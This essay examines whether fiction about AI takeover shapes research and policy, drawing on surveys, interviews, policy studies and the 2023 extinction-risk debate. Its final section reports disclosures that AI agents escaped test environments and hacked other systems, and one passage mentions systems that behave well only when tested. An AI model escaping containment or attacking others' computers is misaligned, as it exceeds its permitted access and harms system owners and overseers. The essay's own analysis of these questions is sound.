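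### What technology executives say about extinction

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely checked in The Obsolete Newsletter whether talk of extinction comes from the top of the AI industry, by collecting public statements from the heads of the largest technology companies. Elon Musk was the only current leader who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

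The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable systems, had all said that AI could cause human extinction. But Lovely found that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had begun to emphasise the benefits more as their companies grew. Musk's emphasis has also changed. Fortune (2026) describes him as consistently presenting AI's future as utopian, and contrasts him with Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

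Executives may not believe what they say in public, since those who fear regulation have a reason to sound calm. Still, the pattern is a problem for Cave's suggestion that privileged men fear superintelligence because they have the most to lose. Few people have more to lose than Zuckerberg or Bezos, and both dismissed the danger. The pattern is less of a problem for Dihal's view that a narrow group shapes AI, because that group can promote hopes as easily as fears.

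## Evidence on whether takeover stories shape research and policy

Dihal and her co-authors argue that stories about AI affect research and policy. Their fullest account of how this could happen is the 2018 report Dihal helped write for the Royal Society.

The report starts from the fact that most people know little about how AI works and judge it by the applications they have used and the stories they have heard about its future. Misleading stories could create false fears that push real problems out of public debate or put people off a useful technology. Politicians who believe these stories, or who respond to voters who care about them, might regulate so heavily that useful work stops, or spend months writing rules for something that never needed any.

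Misplaced hope could do damage too. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who ran the US atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", a claim people still cited as inflated decades later. The Royal Society team thought AI could be overhyped in the same way, and that the hype could draw research money away from less fashionable fields. This is the only way they describe stories misdirecting research funding, and it doesn't involve takeover.

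The team also concluded that extreme fear of a technology can lead people to consider safety early. Some people at the workshops thought that fear of nuclear disasters had helped engineers to make safety part of their working culture. On this account, a frightening film could make regulation better or worse, and knowing that it had frightened a minister would not show which.

The report summarises discussions and does not measure any of these effects. It says that exaggerated hopes and fears "may" contribute to misinformed debate, with "potentially" significant consequences. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, is less careful and warns of "significant consequences for research, funding and regulation". The team wanted a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers, and case studies of particular researchers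 and fields.

At the end of "The Whiteness of AI", Cave and Dihal make the narrower suggestion that people who picture AI as White may think mainly about what it will do for, or to, White middle-class men. Their example is concern about white-collar jobs rather than extinction, and they say the consequences they propose need further investigation. One question to investigate is whether people worry about lawyers' jobs simply because software has become better at legal work.

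Dihal does not give her view of the extinction warnings that many AI researchers signed in 2023 in either text, and no later public statement by her about them has been found. The selected publications on her Imperial College London profile, the latest from 2023, include nothing on existential risk. The closest is the guide to AI images she wrote with Duarte, in which they criticize pictures of thinking robots, but someone who thought extinction quite likely could agree with that criticism.

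### What AI researchers read and what worries them

Sarah Dillon, who edited *AI Narratives* with Cave and Dihal, has studied the influence of stories on researchers more directly. She and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard drew on interviews with twenty AI researchers in the UK about their reading. Dillon (2022) reports in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that literature played a part in what the researchers studied, why they entered the field, how they bonded with colleagues and explained their work, and how they thought about ethics and future societies.

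Most of these influences were indirect. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. Another researcher wanted to work in cognitive robotics because of Asimov's robot stories.

Dillon adds that the famous cases of fiction inspiring technology are often less clear-cut than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story. His fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at a US national laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

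Familiar AI stories, including *The Terminator*, sometimes influenced the researchers, who also had to deal with these stories when talking to the public. Some used a film as an example, while others used it to explain why real AI was nothing like that. When they imagined the societies their work might lead to, they mentioned works including Iain M. Banks's Culture series, in which benevolent AIs run a civilisation. A researcher who draws on Banks for ideas about the future may well worry too little about takeover.

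The interviews give some support to Dihal's claim that the stories come from a narrow group. One major UK research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon warns that a shared canon can also exclude people, particularly if white Anglo-American men wrote most of it, as the interviews suggest.

*What AI researchers read*, the full paper, describes the interviews as a pilot study. Twenty people are enough to identify kinds of influence, but not to estimate how common each one is. The interviewees also could not know what they would have studied if they had never read a novel. Finding out whether takeover fiction makes researchers more afraid of AI would require comparing those who grew up on it with similar colleagues who did not, and the pilot did not include such a comparison.

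In a much larger survey, a team at University College London put one open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team read and categorised 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%.

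These figures are evidence against the idea that Hollywood has made AI researchers fear a robot uprising. In some of the answers Karanam quotes, researchers mention fiction only to reject it. One was worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet. Another complained that the public sees AI as evil, as if everyone lived in a science-fiction film.

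Karanam's conclusion that researchers are not concerned about extinction is too strong, though. The question asked for the biggest worry, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% could still have answered "misinformation". Bias, one of the main present harms, received 4.5%, and hardly anyone would conclude that AI researchers are unconcerned about it. The team also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, although losing control of a system is the central step in the existential-risk argument. The share of researchers whose main worry had something to do with takeover was therefore probably higher than 3.4%, but the two figures can't simply be added, because the categories sum to well over 100% and some answers must fall into several.

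The survey also gives little evidence of where the fears came from. Someone who answered "rogue AI taking over" may have been thinking of a film, a technical paper or an experiment that went wrong.

### Stories in government

Science fiction also turns up in defence policy outside the US Navy report that Dihal found "slightly terrifying". *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, describes American defence officials using popular culture to explain the stakes and military uses of AI. The worry is that talk of Terminators may distract from duller applications that will arrive sooner, such as software that sorts data and supports commanders' decisions. This is plausible, but as with the Navy report, a reference to fiction does not prove influence. To prove it, a historian would need something like minutes or drafts showing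 that a film changed what the defence department bought or banned.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, studied how pictures of AI risk affect government more generally. They use the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about. They chose one text to represent each of three groups. A problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represented people worried about existential risk, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented those who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics who focus on present harms. They compared what each text says about the future, society and its values, the role of science, and how much control people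 have.

MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to disempower or wipe out humanity, and wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit AI development. Andreessen thinks more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle. DAIR wants the communities that technology has harmed to help decide what gets built, and to be able to refuse a system even if it would work. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such visions can narrow the range of policies that governments consider.

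Their comparison clearly shows that people with different pictures of AI ask for different laws. But it covers manifestos, so it cannot show that any of them influenced a government. Three texts are also a small basis for describing three movements, which the researchers partly acknowledge by calling the result a snapshot.

Some of the work Oldenburg and Papyshev cite deals more directly with government. Bareis and Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and usually as part of a long history of technological progress. Governments may have absorbed a story about AI, but it seems to be more about a race to the future than a machine uprising. Bakiner read 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that different groups described the problem in conflicting ways. Oldenburg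 and Papyshev say that criticism of AI's present harms informed the Act, which suggests that lawmakers have not listened only to people who warn of takeover.

Oldenburg and Papyshev explain that in his manifesto, Andreessen associates people who urge caution with old stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, which makes their concerns look childish. If this persuades politicians, *The Terminator* could lead to less regulation of advanced AI, the opposite of the effect critics usually describe.

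### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. That May, more than 100 AI professors and some executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) noted in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that 10 Downing Street had already invoked this risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it.

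Many people who worked on present harms were dismayed. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and gave priority to preventing known kinds of suffering. It also argued that work on today's problems would give researchers chances to reduce existential risk. Brauner and Chan replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that people could take the risk of extinction seriously and still talk about present harms.

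The distraction argument has an obvious basis, because a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend that time on biased hiring software. But without the superintelligence hearing, the committee might have spent the afternoon on an unrelated subject such as fishing quotas. A frightening hearing might also lead the committee to hold a second one about hiring software.

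In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance tried to find out which of these was happening and posted the analysis on an online forum. They leaned towards the existential-risk side, but looked at several kinds of evidence from before and after the warnings of that spring.

The main policy event was President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. These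 examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but they don't show how much time officials would have given those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, and for their organisations, stayed at about the same level or rose after the warnings. The author also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of the same size in searches about copyright. There was no clear effect for most of the other topics. The method relies on the assumption that nothing else, such as a big news story, drove several kinds of search at once, which the author admits is unrealistic. Searches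 also measure public curiosity, which may have little to do with how legislators spend their time.

Critics of present harms kept gaining followers on Twitter at least as quickly as before. Some people may have followed them because of the quarrel about extinction, so the warnings may have brought these critics an audience. Campaign groups also need money, and the early evidence on funding was encouraging. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants in 2023 to groups concerned with present harms, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so any loss of interest might have shown up only later.

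Taken together, this evidence makes a large and immediate loss of attention or money unlikely. It leaves room for a smaller or slower one.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe two stereotyped camps, Ethics and Alignment, and argue that the real range of views is much wider. One of the deepest differences between the camps is over how likely people are to build AI they cannot control. People in the Ethics camp mostly consider this negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future, so they see any money spent on it as wasted. People in the Alignment camp think it will eventually be possible, and some compare focusing only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. This difference helps explain why the argument about distraction has been so hard to end. Much of it is about the size of the risk, which cannot be settled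 by counting grants or searches.

Bristow and his co-authors also find that both camps worry about competition between companies and about companies' lack of accountability, and that they support many of the same policies. Where the remedies overlap, attention to one danger can help with the other. For example, a law that made companies open their systems to outside inspectors could help to expose both a biased hiring tool and a system that behaves well only when it is being tested.

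All of this concerns warnings from researchers, so a critic who blames fiction for neglect of present harms would also have to show that takeover stories caused those warnings or made officials listen to them. The timing makes a simple causal link unlikely. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but extinction from AI became a mainstream political subject only in 2023, soon after the release of the AI model GPT-4 and while well-known researchers were warning about it. The film may still have made the idea easier to grasp, or easier to laugh at.

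### Laws and incidents in 2026

By late 2026, politicians were acting on both kinds of danger. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Reason magazine criticised the bill in November for covering systems that already existed, and Congress had not passed it. In December the European Commission announced that an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, had begun to apply.

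These examples are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction argument, since the measure against an existing harm is law and the one against superintelligence is only a proposal. But they come from different political systems, so they are weak evidence of how any one legislature divides its time.

Officials who worry about losing control of AI can now also point to real events. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

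Such incidents make it much harder to dismiss concern about control as something people got from films, though they fall far short of human extinction and do not show that the agents wanted freedom or power. They also matter for the Royal Society team's argument about bad regulation, which applies only to *false* fears. A rule about containing AI agents might have looked like a response to science fiction in 2018, but regulators now have an ordinary reason to write one, because an agent has broken out and attacked someone else's computers.

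Fiction may still influence what people think happened. The word "escape" suggests a prisoner, and an investigator with the uprising story in mind might look for signs of resentment before checking the agent's instructions or the security of the test environment.
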